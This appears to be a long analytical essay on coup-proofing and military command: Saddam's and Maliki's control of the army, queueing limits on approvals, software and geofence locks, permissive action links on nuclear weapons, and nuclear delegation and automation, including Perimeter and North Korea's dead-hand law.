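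The commander of the Al-Nida Division faced few of these restrictions. He moved a brigade to a new garrison, ran urban warfare drills and contacted other divisions directly during the war. The Baghdad Division, in the same corps, had no such freedom. When interviewers asked the Al-Nida commander why, he answered, "I am a Tikriti and other commanders were not." Both divisions faced the same invasion, so the difference was due to trust rather than military need.

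The rules badly weakened Iraq's defense against the American invasion in 2003. Saddam had loosened his control of the army late in the war with Iran, but now he would not let it have maps of Baghdad. American commanders feared a long fight for the city, but he kept the Guard and the regular army out of it until the first week of April, and on 9 April the Americans pulled down his statue there. He also left Iraq's bridges intact, partly so that he could rush troops across them to put down a revolt, and this let the invaders use the bridges too.

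Much of this evidence comes from defeated generals, who have good reasons to blame a fallen dictator. But officers with different jobs described the same restrictions, and the exception made for a Tikriti is hard to explain as an excuse. It is less clear how much the rules changed the outcome. Saddam's defence minister told interviewers that a real defence would have made the invasion harder for the Americans but would not have stopped them.

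### Maliki's telephone

Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014, led an elected government and a new army that the United States had trained. He too feared a coup, since Iraq had seen six coups and countercoups and seven failed attempts since 1932. *An Unhappy Marriage* (Gaub 2016) describes how he took personal control of the army. He did so mainly through the Office of the Commander in Chief, which began as a coordinating body but came to override the defence and interior ministries. In 2007 he set up regional command centres in the nine most violent provinces, put generals loyal to him in charge and attached the centres to his office. He gave orders directly to officers, sometimes by telephone, and disrupted battle plans by moving troops as he liked.

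Maliki's office also reduced the number of people who could refuse him. Before the office existed, an operation against a named individual needed approval from a ministerial committee, the prime minister, the military chief of staff and three ministers. After the office took over the special forces' headquarters, Maliki increasingly used the special forces against political opponents, and Iraqis nicknamed them "Fedayeen Maliki" after one of Saddam's militias. Officers still needed approval from the top, but Maliki had removed the other approvals that also restrained him.

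In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State advanced on Mosul, and four well-armed Iraqi divisions quickly disintegrated. Gaub concludes that Maliki had succeeded in making the army unable to stage a coup, and that it was also unable to fight a large battle. She treats the broken relationship between politicians and officers as the main cause. It isn't possible to separate the effect of Maliki's direct orders from the army's many other troubles. Most recruits had only three to five weeks of American training, absenteeism and corruption were common, and Maliki had replaced the Kurdish officers of Mosul's two divisions with his own loyalists. Some direct evidence about command does come from the commander of the 17th Division, who resigned in 2013 and complained publicly of "random decision-making".

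Maliki's habits also suited many of his officers. About 70 percent of the officer corps had served under Saddam, and the older officers resisted the decentralized methods that American trainers taught. Division commanders who have spent their careers taking direct orders from the top obey a prime minister's phone call more quickly.

### One approver and too many requests

However the ruler organizes his approvals, the people he trusts can read only so many requests an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows what follows. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a single approver can handle μ an hour on average, some quickly and some slowly. In the simplest textbook model, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is

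delay = 1/(μ − λ) hours, as long as λ is smaller than μ.

An approver who spends five minutes on each request can handle 12 an hour. If 10 arrive an hour, the average delay is 1/(12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes. If 11.5 arrive, it is two hours. A 15 percent increase in requests quadruples the delay because an approver who is nearly always busy has little time to clear a backlog.

| Requests per hour | One approver, 12 an hour | Two approvers, 12 an hour each | One approver, 60 an hour |
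| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 6.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 20 | grows without limit | 16 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The last row is the one that matters in a war, when every unit wants to move at once. With 20 requests an hour and one approver, the backlog grows by eight every hour. After six hours of fighting it reaches 48, and a commander who asks then waits four hours. When several offices must approve in turn, their delays add up, so three 30-minute delays make an hour and a half.

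The table also shows that a second approver cuts the two-hour delay to under seven minutes if either man can approve a request. But then either man could let a coup through, so a plotter needs to win over only one of the two. If both must sign every request, the plotter's task becomes harder, but the delay is at least as long as with one approver. A ruler may rely on one approver because of this tradeoff and because he trusts few men.

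Software can also reduce the delay. If it gathers the papers, checks the forms and recommends an answer, one trusted person might get through 60 requests an hour, and the average delay at 10 requests an hour would fall to 1.2 minutes. But that person would then spend one minute on each request instead of five. Ten requests an hour around the clock come to 87,600 a year, and in most years none of them is cover for a coup. Someone who has approved tens of thousands of requests without harm may stop judging them and accept whatever the software recommends.

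A ruler could instead let software approve routine requests and send only the doubtful ones to a person. If the software clears nine in ten, the approver sees one request an hour. He can spend five minutes judging each and still answer in about five and a half minutes on average. To avoid his review, a plotter would have to make his request look routine.

### What software can take over

Armies already use much of the technology this would need. The US Army's Global Combat Support System–Army tracks units' supplies, repairs and property in one system. Blue Force Tracker, which American forces used widely in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shows the positions of friendly vehicles on a digital map. Geofencing, which triggers a response when a device crosses a line on a map, has long been common in civilian drones. After a drone crashed on the White House lawn in 2015, the Chinese manufacturer DJI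 issued an update that stopped its drones from taking off in central Washington. The designers of these systems wanted to save money, avoid friendly fire or prevent accidents. There is little public evidence that any ruler has combined such tools against his own officers.

AI logistics and tracking systems could do most of the clerical work of approving troop movements and ammunition releases. A logistics system can compare a battalion's requests with each other, which a clerk in one depot can't do. If the battalion plans an exercise 20 kilometres away but asks for enough fuel to drive 200, or requests live shells for a driving course, the software can hold the request and alert the palace. Once a movement is approved, the system can track the vehicles and raise an alarm if one leaves the approved route, so the ruler no longer depends on a bridge guard who may be asleep or part of the plot.

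Plotters will try to switch off the trackers on their vehicles, but trackers also fail by themselves, so one lost signal proves little. If 1 percent of an army's 3,000 vehicles stop reporting on an ordinary night, the ruler gets a list of 30, about as many as the tanks in a battalion. Those 30 would normally be scattered across the country, so the software should raise the alarm if they all belong to one garrison near the capital.

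Software can also rank requests so that a unit under fire doesn't wait behind one that wants to move its field kitchen. This helps only while officers describe their needs honestly. Once they learn that "urgent" requests go first, they will mark most of their requests urgent, and the ranking will be of little use to the approver.

### When the approval system breaks

Units can get permission from the ruler only while they can communicate with him, so he has to decide in advance what his officers should do if the connection fails. If they must wait for permission, an enemy can hold the army in place by cutting the cable or jamming the radio. But if they may act without it, an officer plotting a coup has a reason to cut the cable himself. A ruler who fears his officers more than his neighbours will probably make them wait, even though this leaves the army more vulnerable to an invasion.

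Plotters can also issue false approvals. On 15 July 2016 Turkey's general staff received a warning of a coup and banned military flights and the movement of tanks. The ban helped because it led the plotters to start several hours early, while the streets were still full of people, and the coup failed. But plotters inside the general staff's headquarters sent units a martial-law directive over the army's message network. Even if encryption confirms that an order came from headquarters, plotters may control the headquarters.

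Ammunition controls depend on honest reporting. A depot's software records how many rounds a battalion draws, but somebody in the battalion reports how many it fires. If a unit draws 10,000 rounds for each exercise, fires 9,000 and reports firing them all, it will have 10,000 unrecorded rounds after ten exercises. Loyal officers also have a reason to do this, since they expect the next request to take hours. Slower approvals lead to more of this hoarding, which makes a plotter's stockpile harder to tell apart from the others.

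Rules that require permission may do the most damage when officers follow them too closely. When their orders conflicted, South Vietnamese battalion commanders found it safest to do nothing. Most Iraqi commanders similarly avoided any action that might make the security services suspicious. Software that answers requests for permission within a minute doesn't help officers who are afraid to make them.

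A ruler could reduce this problem by requiring permission only for movements towards the palace, leaving units free to move away from the capital or along the border. Such a rule is easy to enforce with geofencing and would free most of an army to fight. It would fail when the army had to fall back to defend the capital, because a retreating division would look the same on the map as a mutinous one.

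## Locks on weapons: permissive action links and software

A battalion that moves without permission can still fire its weapons, unless the ruler has locked them so that they work only with his approval. The best-known lock of this kind is the permissive action link (PAL), a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from producing a nuclear explosion until someone enters a code held by higher authority. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s, for reasons that had little to do with coups.

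### The soldiers Washington worried about

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for wartime use by its own forces and its NATO allies. American law required it to keep custody of the warheads, but in practice custody could mean very little. That year the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected airfields in Germany and Turkey and found armed aircraft ready for take-off with allied pilots in the cockpits. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) recounts that the main obstacle to an unauthorized flight was one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the visitors that he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

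The committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons, according to documents reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. President Kennedy shared this doubt. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, the National Security Archive writes. American officials wanted the locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or a psychotic soldier trying to fire one.

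Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out what a lock might achieve in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
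4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seizes it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably achieve the first aim and would deter misuse by the troops holding the weapons. The fourth aim was not yet achievable, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest of five programmes. It covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, in both American and allied hands, and was to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority.

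The order of work shows that Washington distrusted its allies more than its own generals. The narrowest of the five programmes covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. A president who feared his own generals would have started with the missiles at home. But in *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until officials had studied a feasibility report. The navy's weapons at sea, which no foreign soldier handled, had no PALs. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin also concludes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) that concern about allies was the original motivation.

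Some people did worry about American officers. A general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later recalled fearing that Power was unstable and knowing that Power had the means to launch the force. He was afraid that one man would start a war, though, not that there would be a coup. A coup in an allied country was a more realistic danger, since the Turkish army had overthrown its government in May 1960. Wiesner didn't mention that danger, but his fourth aim would have covered it.

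### Always and never

Locks create a problem that Feaver sums up as "always/never". A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Almost anything that helps with one of these goals makes the other harder. Tertrais writes that readiness and survival in war call for scattering weapons, moving them and giving commanders authority in advance, while security calls for concentrating them, keeping them still and holding on to the codes.

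The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness and that readiness was more important. Officials replaced an earlier, stricter-sounding name for the locks with "permissive", hoping to placate the chiefs. Commanders eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons could safely leave their bunkers. In a crisis, they could spread the bombs out to make them harder for an enemy to destroy and still control their use.

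Even so, installation was slow. When Greece and Turkey fought in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many American tactical weapons in the region still had no PALs, and installing them took two more years. In the early 1980s about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks. Later PALs take longer codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

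How well a lock serves either half of the problem depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the numbers. If necessary, headquarters could release them to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness of the days before the locks, and the risks as well. Suppose that each code-holder has a 10 percent chance of losing contact with his weapons at the start of a war, and each officer who holds a code has a 1 percent chance per year of joining a plot. If these chances are independent, the choices look like this:

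| Who can unlock weapons | Chance that no weapon can be unlocked in war | Chance per year that a plotter holds a code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler alone | 10% | 0% |
| Five regional commanders | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Fifty unit commanders | practically zero | 39% |

A ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion will choose the first row of the table, where one man holds all the codes, and one who fears invasion more will choose a lower row. Giving one man all the codes also gives an enemy a strong reason to kill him first, a drawback the table leaves out.

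### The disputed zeros

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote a column in 2004 that a blog later reposted as *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013). In it, he described asking Robert McNamara, the defence secretary of the 1960s, about the Minuteman locks. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential to central control. Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but kept every code set to eight zeros until 1977, so they stopped nobody.

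Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems", a separate kind of lock that can sit in the launch equipment instead of the warhead. This correction doesn't settle whether the launch codes were zeros. The air force told Congress in 2014 that eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile, but it has an interest in denying the story, and Blair had worked with the system. Tertrais, writing before that denial, says only that the command "reportedly" bypassed the normal coding until 1977.

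The story is unproven, but it illustrates a real weakness. Whoever sets the code decides whether the lock is effective, and with Minuteman that was the organization the lock was supposed to restrain. Locks do little to help a ruler restrain his generals if he leaves the codes to them.

### Trusting the crew

Britain has mostly done without code locks. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser on defence, recommended PALs. The Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. Crews armed Britain's last air-dropped nuclear bomb, the WE.177, which was in service until 1998, by turning a key like those used on bicycle locks. The commander of a British missile submarine can still fire without a code from outside.

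The navy's answer would sound absurd in a country with a recent coup, but British officers have not tried to seize the state for centuries. Britain also has a strong reason to favour "always". Its submarines may have to retaliate after London has been destroyed, and requiring a code held there could make that impossible. Each prime minister instead writes a sealed letter telling the commander what to do in that case. American submarine commanders were also technically able to launch without outside input until the early 1990s.

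This kind of trust works as long as officers agree on who the government is. French officers disagreed about this only fourteen months after their country's first nuclear test.

### A bomb in the middle of a putsch

On the night of 21–22 April 1961, four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France was then preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. Bruno Tertrais reconstructs the events from memoirs, interviews and information from the French atomic energy commission in the book he edited with Henry Sokolski.

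The commission had planned the test for 1 May, but by 23 April the government in Paris had ordered it for the 24th or as soon as possible after that. The rebel leader, General Maurice Challe, telephoned the officer in charge of the tests, General Jean Thiry, whom he knew from the air force, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry gave a vague answer and hesitated for about a day. The loyalty of the troops around him was in doubt. More than 400 soldiers had come to Reggan for an exercise, some units sympathized more or less openly with the putsch, and the base commander kept the armoured forces out in the desert on the pretext of training.

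A heavily guarded convoy set out for the test tower, about 50 kilometres away, with nothing on board, while an engineer carried the core of the device in his own Citroën 2CV, a small family car. The device exploded at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up. The weather was poor, and the yield was roughly one kiloton, where the designers had expected at least six.

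Writers on nuclear terrorism have often told this as the story of a government destroying a bomb to keep it from rebels. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist, instead put the story in the category of "never happened". Five years later, RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) presented his book on the affair, in which the rebels "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device". Tertrais takes a middle position, arguing that de Gaulle hurried the test to show the rebels and the world who governed France, since a president worried about capture would have ordered the device scuttled at once. Thiry, however, chose the day partly out of fear of a seizure and partly because of the wind and the rising heat.

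The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon, because its final assembly required machinery in the test tower. They might still have used it for blackmail or announced that they had it. A code lock stops a captured weapon from exploding, but it would not have prevented either of these, and a faction that wants to look like the government gains a good deal from possession alone. Feaver notes in the same book that in all four countries it examines, control of nuclear weapons became a sign of who ruled.

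The fate of the device depended on Thiry. Nuclear security scholars Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan see this as the danger, because he seriously considered the rebels' request.

### China separates the warheads from the missiles

The Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966 partly to break his rivals in the leadership, put China in crisis for years. Radical groups attacked officials across the country. The nuclear programme split as well, and in September engineers at the main weapons factory, in Qinghai province, divided into hostile factions. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead across populated parts of western China. Nie Rongzhen, who led the programme, later wrote that the consequences of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate". Some people regarded the test as unauthorized.

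In January 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had the group intercepted. The next month the military commander in Xinjiang threatened to take over the nuclear test site there unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals he had encouraged. In Qinghai a faction from the weapons factory joined the occupation of the provincial newspaper, and troops killed 169 civilians when they retook the building. Premier Zhou Enlai then put the province under martial law and the factory under army control.

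Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais's book, thinks these events shaped how China has guarded its warheads since. Starting in 1969, the army moved the central store to the mountains of Shaanxi province, farther from both the factory and the Soviet border. An organization called 22 Base kept the warheads. It answered to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission and, until 1979, was separate from the missile force that would have fired them. Even after the two merged, warheads normally stayed apart from missiles until an alert.

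Storing warheads separately from missiles serves much the same purpose as a PAL, but relies on distance and a second set of soldiers instead of a code. Neither a rebellious missile brigade nor a rebellious storage unit could launch a nuclear strike alone, because one has only the missiles and the other only the warheads. The weakness of this arrangement is that the weapons may not be available when ordered, since a surprise attack could catch the warheads in storage and moving them depends on railways and roads.

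Stokes cautions that internal disorder may explain only part of the move, since China had surveyed the Shaanxi site as early as 1958 and the army had good reason in 1969 to fear a Soviet strike. China may also be loosening the practice. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China might be keeping about 24 warheads on missiles in peacetime.

### Keys, fences and spare parts

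Most weapons have no PAL, but many now depend on software that someone else controls. Encryption is the oldest example. Military radios, satellite navigation receivers and the transponders that identify friendly aircraft use secret keys, which headquarters issues and periodically replaces. A unit without the current key loses access to the network, and an aircraft without one may look hostile to its own side's air defences. A ruler could withhold keys from officers he suspects. But a unit that already has the current keys can use them until they expire, unless headquarters can erase them remotely. Tank guns and rifles need no key.

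A geofence, such as the one DJI drew around central Washington, is a lock based on location. The manufacturer can remove it, as DJI did in January 2025 when it replaced its compulsory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. Manufacturers and dealers can also lock a machine after it has changed hands. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and harvesters from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and drove some of them more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, but the machines would not start because the dealer had locked them remotely.

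In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing to put pressure on Ukraine, governments that had bought the American F-35 fighter began to ask whether Washington could disable their jets remotely. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of radar and sensors, told the newspaper *Bild* that an F-35 "kill switch" was more than a rumour. The American office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has produced public evidence to contradict them.

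The same Hensoldt spokesman argued more convincingly that Washington wouldn't need a switch. Pilots plan their missions with American software. An American air force unit in Florida prepares the data files that help most foreign F-35s recognize enemy radars, and these files go out of date as enemies change their equipment. Spare parts come from a shared pool that the Pentagon struggles to manage. The US Government Accountability Office reported that only about 55 percent of American F-35s were fit for missions in March 2023. Israel is less exposed than other buyers because it negotiated the right to install its own systems and do more of its own maintenance.

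Losing a foreign supplier weakens an air force slowly. If a fleet lost 3 percent of its flyable aircraft each week, about three quarters would still fly after ten weeks. That could cripple an air force in a long war, but it would not stop a coup. In July 2016, Turkish plotters bombed the parliament in Ankara with American F-16 fighters, and the attempt was over within a day. A ruler who wants protection from his own pilots needs a lock that works within minutes and that he controls himself. If the weapons are imported, the supplier is better placed to build such a lock, and the ruler then depends on a foreign government to side with him and not with his officers.

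### From a locked warhead to an AI-run force

The PAL is a partial model for armed drones and other weapons run by AI, each of which would stay locked until the right authority unlocked it.

PALs guard a small number of nuclear weapons, which no one has used in war since 1945, so unlocking one is a rare and serious event. By contrast, Ukraine's forces were using several thousand drones a day by 2025. If a ruler required a fresh code for each of 3,000 daily flights, his office would have to answer a request every 29 seconds. He would soon unlock whole brigades for weeks at a time, and during those weeks the lock would not protect him from them. It could still work in peacetime, or for units around the capital, which he needs less in a war and has more reason to fear.

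A PAL also requires no judgment from the machine, because it only checks whether the code is correct. A rule such as "do not attack government buildings" requires software to recognize a government building, perhaps at night or from an unfamiliar angle, and any such software will sometimes miss one and sometimes mistake another building for one. A rule based on location depends on navigation signals, which armies in Ukraine jam every day. The designer must therefore decide what a drone should do when it cannot tell where it is, just as a ruler must decide what his officers should do when they lose contact with him.

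The largest difference is that a PAL cannot make a crew obey. It can stop them from firing, but people still have to use the weapon once it is unlocked. A ruler with perfect locks therefore remains exposed to what Paine thinks dictators fear most, soldiers who stand aside. An autonomous weapon receives both permission and orders through the same software, so whoever can unlock it can also order it to attack, with no crew to hesitate as Thiry did.

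Both kinds of lock move power to whoever holds the code, and the code can change hands. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters took the Cheget, the briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike, from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. By one account they held all three Chegets at one point. The commanders of the strategic forces, whom a code system is supposed to keep in check, made the briefcases useless by cutting the plotters off from the nuclear communications network. Pauly and Sagan nevertheless consider it unclear who could have launched what during those three days.

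## Missile and drone forces under loyalist control

A missile crew can wreck a presidential palace, but it can't arrest the ministers, run the television station or disperse a crowd. The Soviet commanders who disabled the plotters' nuclear briefcases in 1991 could not have occupied Moscow with their missiles, although they had enough to destroy a continent. A ruler who keeps live ammunition away from his tank battalions can therefore arm a missile brigade with less worry. He can also base it far from the capital and still have its targets within range.

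Missile forces also need few people, so a ruler with too few trusted kin to staff an army may still have enough for a missile brigade. By Quinlivan's estimate of its share of the population, Saddam's tribe had some 20,000 members in the 1990s. At about seven members for each man of fighting age, it could supply around 2,900 men. They would fill less than a third of a division's lower ranks, but a missile brigade needs only one to three thousand people, including drivers, technicians and guards.

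An armoured attack involves corps staffs, artillery, supply units and neighbouring divisions, who all have to know something of the plan. The ruler orders a missile launch by sending a target, a time and permission to one headquarters, which need not belong to the regular army.

Coup-proofing may make rulers want such weapons. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that leaders who have weakened their armies to prevent coups look for substitutes, including alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, when a foreign enemy threatens them. Their statistical tests on worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 support this. The pattern could partly reflect dangerous neighbourhoods, which give rulers reasons to want these weapons whether or not they distrust their officers.

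### Four strike forces

Missile crews could fire on the palace or threaten to, so rulers still have to worry about who commands the force, who guards the weapons and who can order their release.

| Force | Who commands it | Who guards the weapons | Who can order release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran, Revolutionary Guard Aerospace Force | A general whom the supreme leader appoints | The Guards themselves | The leader; in the 2026 war, reportedly also units acting on advance instructions |
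| North Korea, Strategic Force | Kim Jong Un, with a command body whose members he appoints | Not publicly known | Kim; an advance plan applies if an enemy attacks his command |
| Iraq, missile force in 1991 | An army general under Saddam's direct orders | Saddam's security organs, by most accounts | Saddam; crews had advance authority if nuclear weapons struck Baghdad |
| China, Rocket Force | A commander and a political commissar under the Central Military Commission | A specialized base inside the force | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs |

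Iran's new rulers founded the Revolutionary Guards soon after the 1979 revolution, partly as a counterweight to the regular army, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran International's *Iran releases close shots of missile launch from mountainous area* reports that the Guards' Aerospace Force runs the ballistic missiles, the attack drones and part of the air defences. The regular army therefore doesn't control Iran's main means of striking Israel. When an Israeli air strike killed the force's commander in June 2025, the regular army's generals had no formal say in choosing his successor. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei made the appointment on the proposal of the Guards' commander, Tehran Times' *Leader appoints new IRGC Aerospace Chief after Hajizadeh’s martyrdom* reports.

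North Korea's arrangement is more personal, and outsiders know less about it. Since 2023 state media have described a combined management system for nuclear weapons that they call the "nuclear trigger". Han (2026) writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that simulated strikes with short-range nuclear weapons now include practice in checking that launch orders are genuine. He estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 weapons and produces 7 to 18 more each year. If production continued at that pace, Kim would have about 120 to 260 weapons to control in 2035. Many would be short-range weapons for use near the front, where an officer is most likely to lose touch with Pyongyang.

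Saddam gave his relatives a large part in handling Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel ran the industry that made them, and accounts of the security services say the Special Security Organization, which Saddam's son Qusay later headed, guarded them and hid them from inspectors. Before the 1991 war, Iraq filled about 75 missile warheads with chemical or biological agents. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that missile units had advance authority to fire them if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. Saddam apparently delegated this decision even though his Guard commanders needed approval to start a tank. The officials had reason to present the plan as purely retaliatory, and the inspectors warned that it didn't rule out firing first.

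Xi Jinping made China's missile troops a full service at the end of 2015. The regional commands can direct many of its conventional missiles in a war, but nuclear orders come from the Central Military Commission. Each unit has a political commissar who shares responsibility with its commander, so an order needs the cooperation of two officers with separate career paths. Xi has repeatedly purged the force's leaders, which suggests that he doesn't trust them despite his direct control.

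### When leaders give up the ability to launch

Feaver began the study of this subject with a winter 1992–93 article on new nuclear states. He called a command system "assertive" if leaders keep the ability to launch to themselves and "delegative" if they hand it to officers. He expected rulers who distrust their armies to prefer assertive control, and rulers whose weapons might not survive a surprise attack to lean towards delegation. Feaver had little evidence to test this. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) notes that the most recent nuclear event available to him was India's 1974 test.

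The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks these two categories have held back study of the subject. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019), he argues that every nuclear state delegates at some point, and that the useful question is whether it does so in peacetime, early in a conflict, in the middle of it or at the end. (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications.) He defines delegation as handing over the ability to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the rules permit their use. By that definition, a missile crew with an unlocked warhead on its launcher already has delegated power, even if the crew would be executed for using it.

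Giles David Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021) tries to explain when rulers hand over weapons to the military. Its three variables are whether a conventionally stronger enemy is nearby, how serious the domestic threats to the regime are, and how much autonomy the military has. Arceneaux tests them on India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. A strong neighbour gives a ruler reason to hand over weapons early in a crisis, while the risk of a coup gives him reason to wait.

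Pakistan shows why the military's autonomy matters. Its army has seized power several times, so elected leaders have good reason to keep nuclear weapons out of its hands. But the army's own Strategic Plans Division manages the arsenal, so civilians are hardly in a position to withhold it. Fear of a coup leads to centralized nuclear control only where the leader who fears it already has power over the military.

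Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that delegating launch ability early in a crisis makes escalation to nuclear use more likely. A ruler who delays delegation because he fears his officers may therefore reduce the danger of an unauthorized launch.

### Machines in place of officers

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents" can keep control. They add that this might especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup or interference by its military elite. Automation would leave fewer officers able to join a plot or refuse an order.

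Horowitz and colleagues mention this only briefly, in their introduction. Most of their paper concerns a different fear, that an enemy could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could retaliate. They expect governments with that fear to accept more risk from automation, by speeding up warning systems, using uncrewed launchers or automating parts of the launch process. Governments confident in their ability to retaliate have less to gain from automation.

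A ruler can fear both a coup and an enemy strike on his bunker. He wants weapons that do nothing without him in case of a coup, but that still work after he is dead in case of a strike. Software can meet both requirements only if someone decides beforehand what will count as evidence that an enemy has killed him.

Removing the crew also removes a safeguard, because nobody on board a nuclear-armed drone has physical control of the weapon, and the drone depends on its radio link and programming while on patrol. Horowitz and colleagues warned that hackers might take over an uncrewed launcher, and cited the American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011 as an example of what can go wrong. They also judged the machine learning of 2019 too immature for nuclear operations and expected most nuclear states to hold back. AI has improved enormously since then, but the objections about hacking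 and missing crews don't depend on how capable the software is. There is no documented case of a regime automating its nuclear forces because it feared a coup.

### Perimeter

The usual precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers often call the "dead hand". Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct its working mainly from interviews with former Soviet officers and officials:

1. The leadership would switch the system on during a crisis.
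2. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers would launch communication rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

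Several sources confirm that the Soviet Union operated such a system, but they are vague about how much of it was automatic. Other former officials said that the Soviets studied a dead hand, and may have built one, but never deployed it. These officials may have meant a fully automatic version without the duty officers. The claim that a machine alone could have started a nuclear war is therefore the least well-supported part of this account.

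The Soviets kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, although a deterrent normally works only if the enemy knows about it. Former officers explained that the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, not to guard against a coup. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain would not have to fire on an ambiguous warning.

Perimeter is an awkward model for a ruler who fears his officers, because it would have bypassed the normal chain of command and left the final decision to whoever was on duty. Two of its conditions limit that risk, since the leadership had to activate it and a nuclear weapon had to explode. A conspirator can cut a telephone line, but he would have great difficulty faking the light, radiation, shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion all at once. A system that reacted only to the ruler's silence would be much more dangerous, because a palace coup also silences the ruler.

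### Orders for after the ruler's death

North Korea's 2013 law allowed nuclear use to repel or retaliate against an attack by a hostile nuclear state. A 2022 law also permits a nuclear strike if North Korea detects an imminent attack, even a non-nuclear one, on its leadership or nuclear command, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. Only Kim can decide to use the weapons, but if an attack by hostile forces endangers his command and control, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

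"Automatically" may not mean by machine. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda reads the wording as a possible sign that a senior official would authorize strikes if Kim died. An official who knows he will inherit the arsenal gains something from Kim's death, but if nobody knows who inherits it, the weapons may not be fired when Kim wants them to be. Sealed orders, like the British prime minister's letters to submarine commanders, would keep the name secret until it was needed. Somebody would still have to judge whether a foreign enemy or a rival in Pyongyang had cut off communications.

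In May 2026, newspapers reported that North Korea had added a provision for automatic nuclear strikes to its revised constitution. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* called it a dead man's switch and quoted a "revised Article 3". The quoted wording is nearly identical to Article 3 of the country's 2022 nuclear law, so the reports may have confused the two documents. The better-supported change is that the constitution now puts Kim Jong Un, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, in command of the nuclear forces. North Korea published the full text in November, and *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that it strengthens his authority.

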